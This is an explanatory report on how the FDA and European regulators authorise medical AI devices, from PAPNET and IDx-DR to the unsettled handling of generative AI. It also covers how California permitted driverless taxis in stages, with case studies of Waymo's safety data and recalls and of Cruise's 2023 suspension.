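The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been approving AI devices for three decades. In 1995 it approved PAPNET, which used a neural network to recheck cervical smears that laboratory staff had judged normal. PAPNET displayed the 128 most suspicious spots on each slide, and a person decided whether any mattered. The FDA authorised only ten AI devices in the first ten years but 295 in 2025 alone, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,600 entries by September 2026, but apparently none used generative AI, which writes text or makes images.

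Approval of a medical AI device depends mostly on how often it gives the right answer, and the required accuracy is usually modest. This standard works well for a learned system that chooses among a few possible answers but poorly for a chatbot. Most generative AI in medicine has reached doctors and patients through uses that need no approval.

### What the FDA's list can show

The latest update to the list seems to be from 4 September 2026. IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy, counts 1,614 entries, with the most recent decision dated 29 June. In September a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade news site, that the FDA had not yet authorised a device that uses generative AI. *The Medical Futurist*'s *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) likewise reports no authorised device that uses a large language model. No such authorisation appears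 to have been reported since then. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency still had to develop its policy in early November.

The list isn't conclusive, because the FDA compiles it by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries of its decisions and warns that it is not comprehensive. In July 2025 the FDA said it would look for ways to tag devices that contain foundation models, the broadly trained networks that also appeared in the German rail project. Two recent products also seem at first to contradict the spokesperson.

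In January 2026, Aidoc, a company that makes software for radiologists, announced FDA clearance for a system that checks CT scans for urgent conditions so that radiologists can read the worrying ones first (Aidoc, 2026). AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system* reports that it covers 14 conditions, 11 of them new. An earlier version of Aidoc's foundation model already had clearance for flagging rib fractures. The new system is also built on a foundation model, but it is not generative. For each condition, it either raises a flag or does not, so testers can count its errors in the usual way.

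For the 11 new conditions, the company reports an average sensitivity of 97% (the share of real cases the software flags) and an average specificity of 98% (the share of unaffected scans it doesn't flag). If errors on different conditions were independent, about 20% of scans showing none of the 11 would get at least one false flag. That rate is tolerable when a flag only changes the order in which radiologists read the scans.

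The other product, UpDoc, does contain a language model. The app helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, and its maker describes it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, under a plan set by the patient's own doctor. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry for UpDoc classifies it as a drug dose calculator. The agency's public summary of the decision mentions a "Conversation Service" but not AI or a language model, so a search for AI terms could easily miss it. The spokesperson's statement is therefore defensible if "generative AI device" means one in which the generative model performs the medical function, but at least one cleared product contains a language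 model.

### Three routes to market

A maker can bring a medical device to the US market in three main ways. The counts come from IntuitionLabs and cover the September list.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one | 1,553 (96.2%) |
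| De Novo | The device is new in kind and its risk is low or moderate | It is reasonably safe and effective, under controls that later devices of the kind must also meet | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | The device is in the highest risk class | It is reasonably safe and effective on its own evidence, usually including clinical studies | 21 (1.3%) |

PAPNET went through premarket approval, but nearly all of its successors have used the 510(k) route. On that route, the maker names an older device, called the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use. If the technology is different, the maker must also show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device performs about as well.

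This comparison avoids much of the difficulty that learned systems cause in aviation and rail. Suppose a company has a network that looks for bleeding in brain scans, and an older product already does the same job. The company can run its network on several hundred scans with known answers and compare its accuracy with the older product's. Because this evidence is about the network's answers, nobody has to trace a requirement to particular weights. A radiologist usually reads the scan too, so reviewers require less accuracy from the network.

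Because each device is judged against an earlier one, called the predicate, small losses in performance can add up. If reviewers accepted a loss of up to two percentage points of sensitivity each time, sensitivity could fall by ten points over five generations without any device failing its comparison. The predicate may also have entered the market without evidence that it helped patients.

UpDoc's clearance shows how little new evidence the 510(k) route can require. Its predicate was d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator that doesn't converse with patients. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* marks clinical studies as "not applicable". The agency relied on studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely, and on software documents, including traceability from the intended use to the software's functions. UpDoc could supply this traceability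 because engineers wrote the dosing rules. The FDA took 85 days from receipt to decision. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, notes that adding the conversational agent did not require the De Novo route.

The design is similar to Joby's plan to surround learned functions in an aircraft with conventional software. The language model still poses some risk. If it records a spoken blood sugar reading of 115 as 150, the algorithm will calculate the wrong dose even though it is working as designed. In January 2024, UpDoc's founders were already describing a tool directed by clinicians, so the company isn't a clear case of one scaling back its plans.

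Public evidence that cleared devices help patients is scarce. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and published research for every AI device cleared up to December 2025. Only 34 devices had links to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The other devices may still be accurate, since their makers may have filed tests on stored scans that never appeared in a registry. But even a perfectly accurate detector would not improve outcomes if doctors would have found the same problems without it.

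### A device that diagnoses without a doctor

The FDA asked for much stronger evidence when a learned system would make the diagnosis itself. Diabetes can damage the retina, and a person may notice nothing until it is too late to save their sight. Screening prevents most of this loss, but many patients never get screened, partly because eye specialists are scarce. One such system, IDx-DR, analyses photographs of the retina in a primary care clinic and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and needs to see a specialist. No doctor reviews the photographs at the time.

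The *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of the eye disease. It worked as follows:

1. Clinic staff completed a standard training course, then photographed each patient's eyes and ran the system.
2. Certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes, along with a scan that shows the layers of the retina.
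3. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded those images on an established scale of severity.
4. The researchers compared the system's answer with the experts' grade.

The experts found more than mild disease in 198 people, 23.8% of those analysed. The system exceeded both of the researchers' preset targets, with a sensitivity of 87.2% against a target of 85% and a specificity of 90.7% against a target of 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be somewhat below the target. The system could give a result for 96.1% of patients.

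In a group of 1,000 similar patients with usable photographs, these rates would mean about 208 correct referrals, 71 unnecessary ones and 30 missed cases. Missing 13% of cases can be acceptable in this screening because the disease usually progresses slowly, a later screening may catch what the first one missed, and many patients would otherwise not be screened at all. The same miss rate would rule out a runway camera. Because such a high miss rate can be acceptable here, one trial with about 200 affected patients was enough to measure whether the system met its target, which no practical test could do for aviation's critical functions.

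The FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route in April 2018. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer accepts contractual liability for the system's diagnoses, which the paper calls exceptional. A rival system, EyeArt, received clearance in 2020, also based on a pivotal trial, so later entrants don't necessarily win clearance with weaker evidence.

### How an approved model may change

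The trial tested a frozen version of IDx-DR, and *AEGIS* confirms that medical devices with learned components are still generally locked after authorisation. Freezing keeps the test results relevant to the product on sale, but the product can still become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners and the mix of patients changes. A slow decline in accuracy can also go unnoticed because it is not an event that must be reported to the FDA's database of device problems.

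Makers used to have to either leave a model unchanged or file a new application for each significant change. They can now submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes so that the FDA can review them along with the original device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without filing a new application.

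One example in the FDA's guidance, as StarFish Medical recounts, is software for intensive care that analyses a patient's vital signs and sounds an alarm at early signs of instability. Suppose the authorised version detects 90% of unstable episodes and gives eight false alarms a day on each ward. The plan lets the company retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that it still detects at least 90% of episodes and gives no more than six false alarms. An update would then go through the four parts of the protocol that the FDA recommends:

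1. *Data*. The company collects new patient records in the way the plan describes and locks some of them away for testing, where the people who train the model cannot see them.
2. *Retraining*. Engineers retrain the parts of the model that the plan allows them to change, using the methods it specifies.
3. *Evaluation*. They test the new version on the locked records and compare it with both the original version and the latest one. It detects 91% of episodes and gives five false alarms a day, so it passes.
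4. *Release*. The company installs the update, revises the labelling, tells the hospitals what has changed, and watches how the new version performs.

If the new version had detected only 88% of episodes, the company would have had to record the failure and keep the old version, even if false alarms had fallen to two a day. It could repeat the test only if it traced the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Comparing each update with the original as well as the latest version prevents a series of slightly worse updates from adding up to a large decline.

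If the engineers discovered that the retrained model could predict instability 15 minutes before it begins, the company would need a new submission, even though this might be the most valuable improvement of all. The change falls outside the plan because the alarm would have a new meaning, nurses would respond to it differently, and nobody has agreed how to test it. FDA Law Blog explains that planned changes must generally stay within the device's intended use, although the FDA leaves some room for changes to the conditions or patients it is meant for.

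The maker of Fibresolve has used such a plan to retrain its model, which helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA had authorised the plan with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, no patient could appear in both the training and the test data, and the maker had to check that results for subgroups were no worse than before.

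A larger change can mean a new study, as the successor to IDx-DR shows. Its maker wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the prospective study that followed, which ran at eight clinics for nearly nine months in 2023.

Change plans are practical in medicine because the accuracy targets are modest. A company can retest each update on a few hundred new cases, whereas rebuilding a driverless car's record would take millions of miles. Most makers still don't use change plans. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026) reports that 30 devices, or 10.2% of those cleared in 2025, had one. In the second quarter of 2026, 12 of 86 authorisations (14%) referred to one, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances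 and De Novos* (2026). The two counts may use slightly different definitions, so they are weak evidence of growth.

### Why open-ended text is hard to approve

IDx-DR has very few possible answers, so the researchers could mark each one right or wrong. Chest X-ray reports drafted by a model can't be marked this way, because two good reports can use different words and mention different details, so a radiologist has to judge each one. Each report also makes many statements. If it makes 20, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, about 18% of reports will contain at least one error. Some errors will be harmless, but putting a collapsed lung on the wrong side could be very serious. The testers would therefore have to grade errors by severity, and experts may disagree about the grades.

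The model may also produce different reports from the same X-ray. If it talks to patients, they can type anything, so no test set can cover every possible conversation. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA's concerns include fluent but false statements, unclear limits on what a device is for, and models from other companies that the device maker cannot inspect.

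Unclear limits are a particular problem for change control plans. The alarm system's intended use determined which changes its plan covered, but a model that will answer any question has no comparable boundary. The device maker also may not choose when the model changes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* points out that a company supplying the underlying foundation model could update it for its own reasons.

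In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on these problems. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in it, and the agency stresses that it is not even draft guidance. One idea, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026), is to base the requirements for a device on how much its output matters to the patient's care and how independently it acts. Another is a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on physician training, with benchmark tests first and then confirmation in clinical use.

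Exams work for physicians, even though no medical school tests its students on every possible patient, because somebody who passes usually knows a lot of related material and has ordinary common sense. A model's abilities may be less even, so a good score is weaker evidence of how it would handle questions that weren't on the exam.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, or have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations. This resembles confidence bootstrapping for driverless cars and has the same drawback for the public. A pilot programme called TEMPO already exempts companies from authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

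Some generative tools have "breakthrough" status, which gives the developer closer contact with the FDA and faster review but does not permit sale. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) describes one such tool, which assesses chest X-rays and drafts reports. Preliminary data suggest that it makes radiologists 18% more efficient.

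### Uses that need no approval

A developer can avoid all of this if its product is not legally a medical device. In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition, including some that help clinicians make decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), both from law firms, set out the conditions. To qualify for the exemption, decision-support software must:

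- not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces;
- work by displaying or analysing medical information, such as patient records and treatment guidelines;
- support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

These conditions exempt an advisory function on the assumption that a human can check it. The last condition is the difficult one for a language model, because the model can give reasons and cite sources, but its stated reasons may not match the computation that produced its answer. A doctor who has time can still check the sources, but may instead accept the model's suggestion without much thought, a tendency called automation bias. Missed warnings are also as hard to notice here as in rail inspection.

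In 2022 the FDA issued guidance that interpreted the exemption fairly narrowly. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions with no basis in the law and was holding back useful software. On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced that guidance with a looser version. The agency had treated software that gives a single recommendation as a device, but it no longer intends to enforce this where only one option is clinically appropriate. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes the FDA commissioner's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, and notes that the agency, unusually, did not ask for public comment first.

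In *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte expects the change, together with new guidance on wellness products, to let more technologies reach the market without review. Goodman and Morgan, two researchers at the University of Maryland, objected in *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) that the FDA had relaxed key requirements for many generative tools that suggest diagnoses. They called for more safety research to keep up with the use of these tools. Tools that give such advice directly to patients generally still count as medical devices, according to CITI Program, a provider of research training.

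Note-taking tools avoid approval in a different way. They record a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, which counts as administrative work. But an error can still affect treatment. If a patient reports a penicillin allergy, the tool records that there is none, and the doctor signs the note without noticing, the next doctor may prescribe penicillin. The law relies on the doctor who signs the note to catch such errors.

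The best evidence that the lack of an approval method redirected medical AI concerns this kind of administrative product. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that many of them were concentrating on tools outside the FDA's reach until it clarified its requirements, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". She is well placed to know, but she did not name any companies or abandoned plans, and note-taking would be an attractive market anyway. Other developers in the same article were less troubled. The head of Aidoc, for example, called specific guidance helpful but not critical.

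Consumer chatbots are the largest group of unreviewed products. The FDA's authority over a product depends on its intended use, which the agency judges largely from the maker's claims. A company needs authorisation to sell an app for treating depression, but not to offer a general chatbot that can discuss depression with users. Developers that make the most specific claims therefore have to provide the most evidence, although a general product may have far more users.

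Mental health shows how large this gap has become. Steptoe reports that the FDA has authorised no AI device for mental health, while OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. Other authorities have started to act instead, though only after people have used the products, whereas approval would have come first. Illinois banned therapy by AI in August 2025, and Rhode Island followed in June 2026. California courts are handling about a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and other harm.

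### The sepsis model that hospitals tested late

Among AI tools that went around approval, the best-documented failure is a non-generative model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic built the model into the electronic records system it supplies to many US hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals used the model without FDA authorisation and with little independent evidence of how well it worked.

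*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model updated each patient's score every 15 minutes, and the researchers checked whether the score passed an alert threshold before sepsis began.

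Epic had reported that its model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76–83% of the time. In Michigan the figure was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

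The test covered only one hospital system, and results depend on its patients and on how researchers define the start of sepsis. Still, it needed only records that the hospital already had, so anyone with access to them could have run it before the model went into use. An FDA review might not have caught the problem, because the model would have looked reasonably good if reviewers had seen only Epic's own figures. They would have had to ask for results from hospitals that played no part in its development.

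### European rules and the AI Act

The European Union leaves the assessment of most medical devices to notified bodies, mostly private organisations authorised by national governments, rather than to a central agency. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs such an assessment, and there is no broad exemption for advice that a doctor can check. Prof. Valmed, a German assistant that uses a language model to answer doctors' clinical questions, obtained European certification in 2025. In the US, a similar product might qualify as exempt decision support. A market may therefore lack authorised language-model devices partly because its law exempts some of them, as well as because they are hard to assure.

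Europe has been stricter about updates. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that an update may count as a significant change and require a new assessment, and that the cost often leads manufacturers to sell static models. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform that would introduce change control plans like the American ones, but these would help only with changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies.

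The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including many medical devices, in areas such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. The Act allows for changes that the maker defined in advance. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be, and that its concept of a "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the device rules. The same update could need a new assessment under one law but not the other.

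The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards were late, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 August 2028. For high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The reform of the device rules would go further by moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly.

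## How did driverless taxis reach the road without an agreed test of safety?

In 2020 Waymo began carrying the public around Phoenix in cars with nobody at the wheel. Learned software helps decide when these cars brake for a pedestrian, and no human can catch a mistake in time. No standard specified how safe such a car had to be, and none does now. Regulators instead gave companies limited permission to operate, widened it as the companies built up a record, and kept the power to withdraw it.

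### What the car standards leave open

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics since 2011, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a bug in the code. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could do so, and how easily the driver could keep control. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. A fault that could kill someone in everyday driving is rated B if nearly all drivers could keep control, and D if many could not. A driverless car has no driver to keep control, so more of its faults are rated D.

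The standard suits failures like that of a Pony.ai test car in California in October 2021. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), tiny rounding errors caused a diagnostic check to report that the car was not where it should be. The driving system shut down, and within 2.5 seconds the car crashed into a street sign. Engineers could find the faulty code and correct it.

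A driverless car can also do something dangerous when nothing in it is broken. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes Waymo cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. The software either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers design shortcomings like these. Developers look for the conditions that trigger them, then improve the design or keep the car away from those conditions. They also have to search for dangerous situations nobody has thought of yet. But the standard does not fix how much remaining risk is acceptable, so each developer sets and defends its own criterion.

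The UL 4600 standard, first published in 2020, covers the whole driverless vehicle. The developer writes a safety case that addresses each topic on a long list or explains why it does not apply, and an independent assessor checks the argument. The standard sets no pass mark, so two companies could choose different safety targets and both conform.

US law doesn't require any of the three, and federal regulators don't approve driving software before it goes on the road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides who may operate there, but it acknowledges in the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules that "no single overarching safety standard exists" for automated driving.

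### Permission in stages

California legalised testing with a driver in 2012, and since April 2018 its rules have also allowed testing and commercial service without one. A company normally tests first with a safety driver, then with nobody at the wheel, and then applies for a deployment permit to serve the public. A robotaxi company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to charge fares.

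At each stage, the company states the conditions in which its cars will operate, called the operational design domain, and must keep the cars within them. This limits the harm and keeps the test conditions close to the conditions of use, but the results are less reliable for predicting how the cars would perform in another city or on a freeway.

Few companies complete California's permit process. The California State Assembly reports that 36 had permits to test with a driver in June 2026, down from a peak of 58. Six had received permits to test without a driver. Three had received permits for driverless deployment, and only one or two of those permits were still in force.

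The 2018 rules set no minimum mileage for moving from one stage to the next. Rules adopted in April 2026 require at least 50,000 miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This is far too little to measure safety. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.19 per 50,000 miles. A car with five times that rate would still have a 39% chance of finishing the 50,000 miles without an injury crash.

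The mileage rule can therefore only screen out companies that are plainly not ready. The more demanding new requirement is that a company describe its safety case. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires the safety case to cover functional safety (the subject of ISO 26262), safety of the intended function (ISO 21448), and AI safety, among other things. The company must summarise its evidence but need not submit all of it. The DMV may consult outside experts, but the rules give those experts no threshold to apply.

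### From one suburb to thirteen areas

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. In 2018 California allowed it to test driverless cars in parts of Mountain View, Palo Alto and three neighbouring towns. Automotive Fleet reported that the company hoped to launch a driverless ride service in Phoenix by the end of that year. A service opened that December, but with safety drivers and for a small group of invited customers. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020.

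Other forecasts were less accurate. In 2018 Waymo announced plans for up to 20,000 Jaguar cars within about four years, enough for a million trips a day. In November 2026 its whole driverless fleet was 4,488 vehicles. General Motors planned a large robotaxi service for 2019, and Ford planned one for 2021. Both have since closed those businesses.

Waymo was free to remove its safety drivers in Phoenix in 2018, because Arizona required little more than a written statement that the cars complied with the law. Waymo chose not to, so California's permits can't explain the delay in Phoenix. Its cars may not have been good enough, or the company may not have had enough evidence to trust them.

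After Phoenix, Waymo's service reached San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Public freeway rides began in November 2025. That month the DMV also approved a much larger area of California, including San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo asked the CPUC to accept the matching passenger safety plan in January 2026, and the CPUC approved it on 14 August (CPUC, 2026), almost nine months after the DMV's approval. By November 2026 Waymo had 13 operating areas, five of them with freeway service, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

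### What 271 million miles show

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. They had 82% fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance, or about 183 instead of 1,024. The company's researchers got this figure as follows:

1. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that all self-driving companies must file with NHTSA, and counted every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault.
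2. They took human crashes from police records in the same counties and left out freeways.
3. Many people never report a crash to the police, so they raised the human figure on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are missing.
4. They weighted the human figure towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile.

Without the third step, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. But the result doesn't seem to depend on this adjustment, because Waymo also found 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and it made no such correction there.

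The reduction is uneven across types of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

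Almost half of Waymo's crashes are front-to-rear. Some of these are probably human drivers hitting a robotaxi from behind, which the robotaxi can only partly prevent by driving well. But a robotaxi can also cause such a crash by braking for no reason, and the published counts do not separate the two kinds of crash.

For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction is 95%, but this is based on only three Waymo crashes against an expected 58. With so few crashes, the true rate could be almost three times as high, which would still be a reduction of about 85%. Waymo excludes cases for which it could not get a police report, so the count may be slightly low.

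### How far outsiders agree

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. But *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, an article in The Argument defending the figures, conceded that some of the analyses came only from Waymo's own staff.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published an independent check, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The institute's researchers removed duplicates from the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. The reduction for injury crashes was 81%, very close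 to Waymo's own figure.

The results for individual cities match less well. The institute found that all police-reportable crashes fell by only 35% in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix. Waymo's figures for injury crashes show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, so they don't directly contradict each other. But Waymo's crash rate is similar in both cities, while its estimate of the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so much of the San Francisco result depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

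Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who led the writing of UL 4600, objects to stronger claims about saving lives. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman estimates that the cars must drive a billion miles before anyone can judge their effect on deaths. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for this. Its total is now close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that figure applies only to a record without a death. The California State Assembly counts two deaths in crashes that self-driving companies have reported since 2021.

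In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman also objects to the comparison with the average human driver, because that average includes drunk people and people in old cars without modern safety features. Waymo has a partial answer about old cars. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, done with Waymo, compared claims for Waymo's cars with claims for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and still found 90% fewer injury claims. There is no similar answer about drunk drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

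The crash figures also pool every version of the software, so they are weak evidence about the next one. Waymo uses an internal safety case, rather than the crash data, to approve a release. The crash data then serve as a check on whether that internal process works.

The public also cannot compare one company with another. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) attributes this to inconsistent reporting. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. The insurance institute found 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Waymo's rival Cruise but could not calculate a crash rate.

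### Cruise

In August 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary competing with Waymo in San Francisco, to charge for rides around the clock. Within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency responders, stalled at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke the company's permits, which it considered too drastic. Cruise agreed to halve its fleet instead.

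On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then started moving again and dragged her 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car was trying to pull over out of traffic, which is normally the safe response to a crash.

According to the DMV, Cruise showed officials a video that stopped before the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees knew about the dragging and had not pointed it out. On 24 October the DMV suspended the company's permits for driverless testing and deployment, citing the danger to the public and the misrepresentation. Cruise never got them back. In November 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

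General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in late 2024 and confirmed in February 2025 that it would not return. It now uses the technology in Super Cruise, a system that assists a human driver. This change is better evidence of redirection than most cases, but General Motors attributed it to cost and growing competition. Cruise might also have survived the crash if it had been open about what happened, since the DMV had been willing to compromise a few weeks earlier.

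### Waymo's suspension from freeways

Waymo's 82% figure does not cover freeways, because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. It began carrying passengers on freeways anyway, and the cars soon had trouble with construction zones. The dates below come from The Washington Times (2026) and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
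|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times |
| 18 May | Seven cars near San Francisco drive between lane closure cones; freeway rides stop that month |
| June | Waymo recalls the software, and later resumes freeway rides |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active closure on Route 101 |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
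| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways |

The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". It could act without stopping the whole service because the April 2026 rules let it restrict a company's roads, hours, area or fleet size. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states too, but kept operating on city streets.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 driverless vehicles. A recall here means a software update, since Waymo owns the cars. One recall deals with closed freeway lanes and had no remedy when Waymo announced it. The other deals with police directing traffic by hand, and follows a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly blocked from view. Waymo finished that update on 6 November.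 *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) adds that the company knew of no collisions or injuries from the freeway closures.

The June recall evidently hadn't solved the construction problem, and Waymo's fixes had fallen short before. In December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 vehicles because they could drive past stopped school buses, which is illegal when the bus's red lights are flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists only software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* criticises the company for continuing to drive near school buses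 after at least two failed fixes.

The good crash record is compatible with the repeated failures because passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed lane rarely ends in a crash. A car can do either many times with little effect on its injury rate, but it may eventually do so when a child is crossing or a worker is standing in the lane.

### Does the power to withdraw permission provide assurance?

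The DMV can suspend a permit, which limits how long an unsafe system can stay on the road and so makes it more tolerable to start a service with weak evidence. On the first day, this power is only a substitute for assurance, because it provides no evidence that the car is safe. The service produces that evidence as it runs, as in the confidence bootstrapping described earlier.

How well this works depends on how often failures happen and how much harm each one does. Suppose a robotaxi is three times as dangerous as a human driver, but nobody knows it yet. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would cover a million miles in about ten weeks and have around 11 injury crashes, where human drivers would have about four. The regulator would notice the problem after seven or eight extra crashes. Now suppose a critical aircraft function fails 1,000 times as often as aviation's target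 allows. A fleet of 100 aircraft would have a catastrophic failure about once every three years, so regulators could learn of the problem only from a disaster. This is probably the main reason learned systems were allowed to drive on city streets while they were still not allowed to land airliners.

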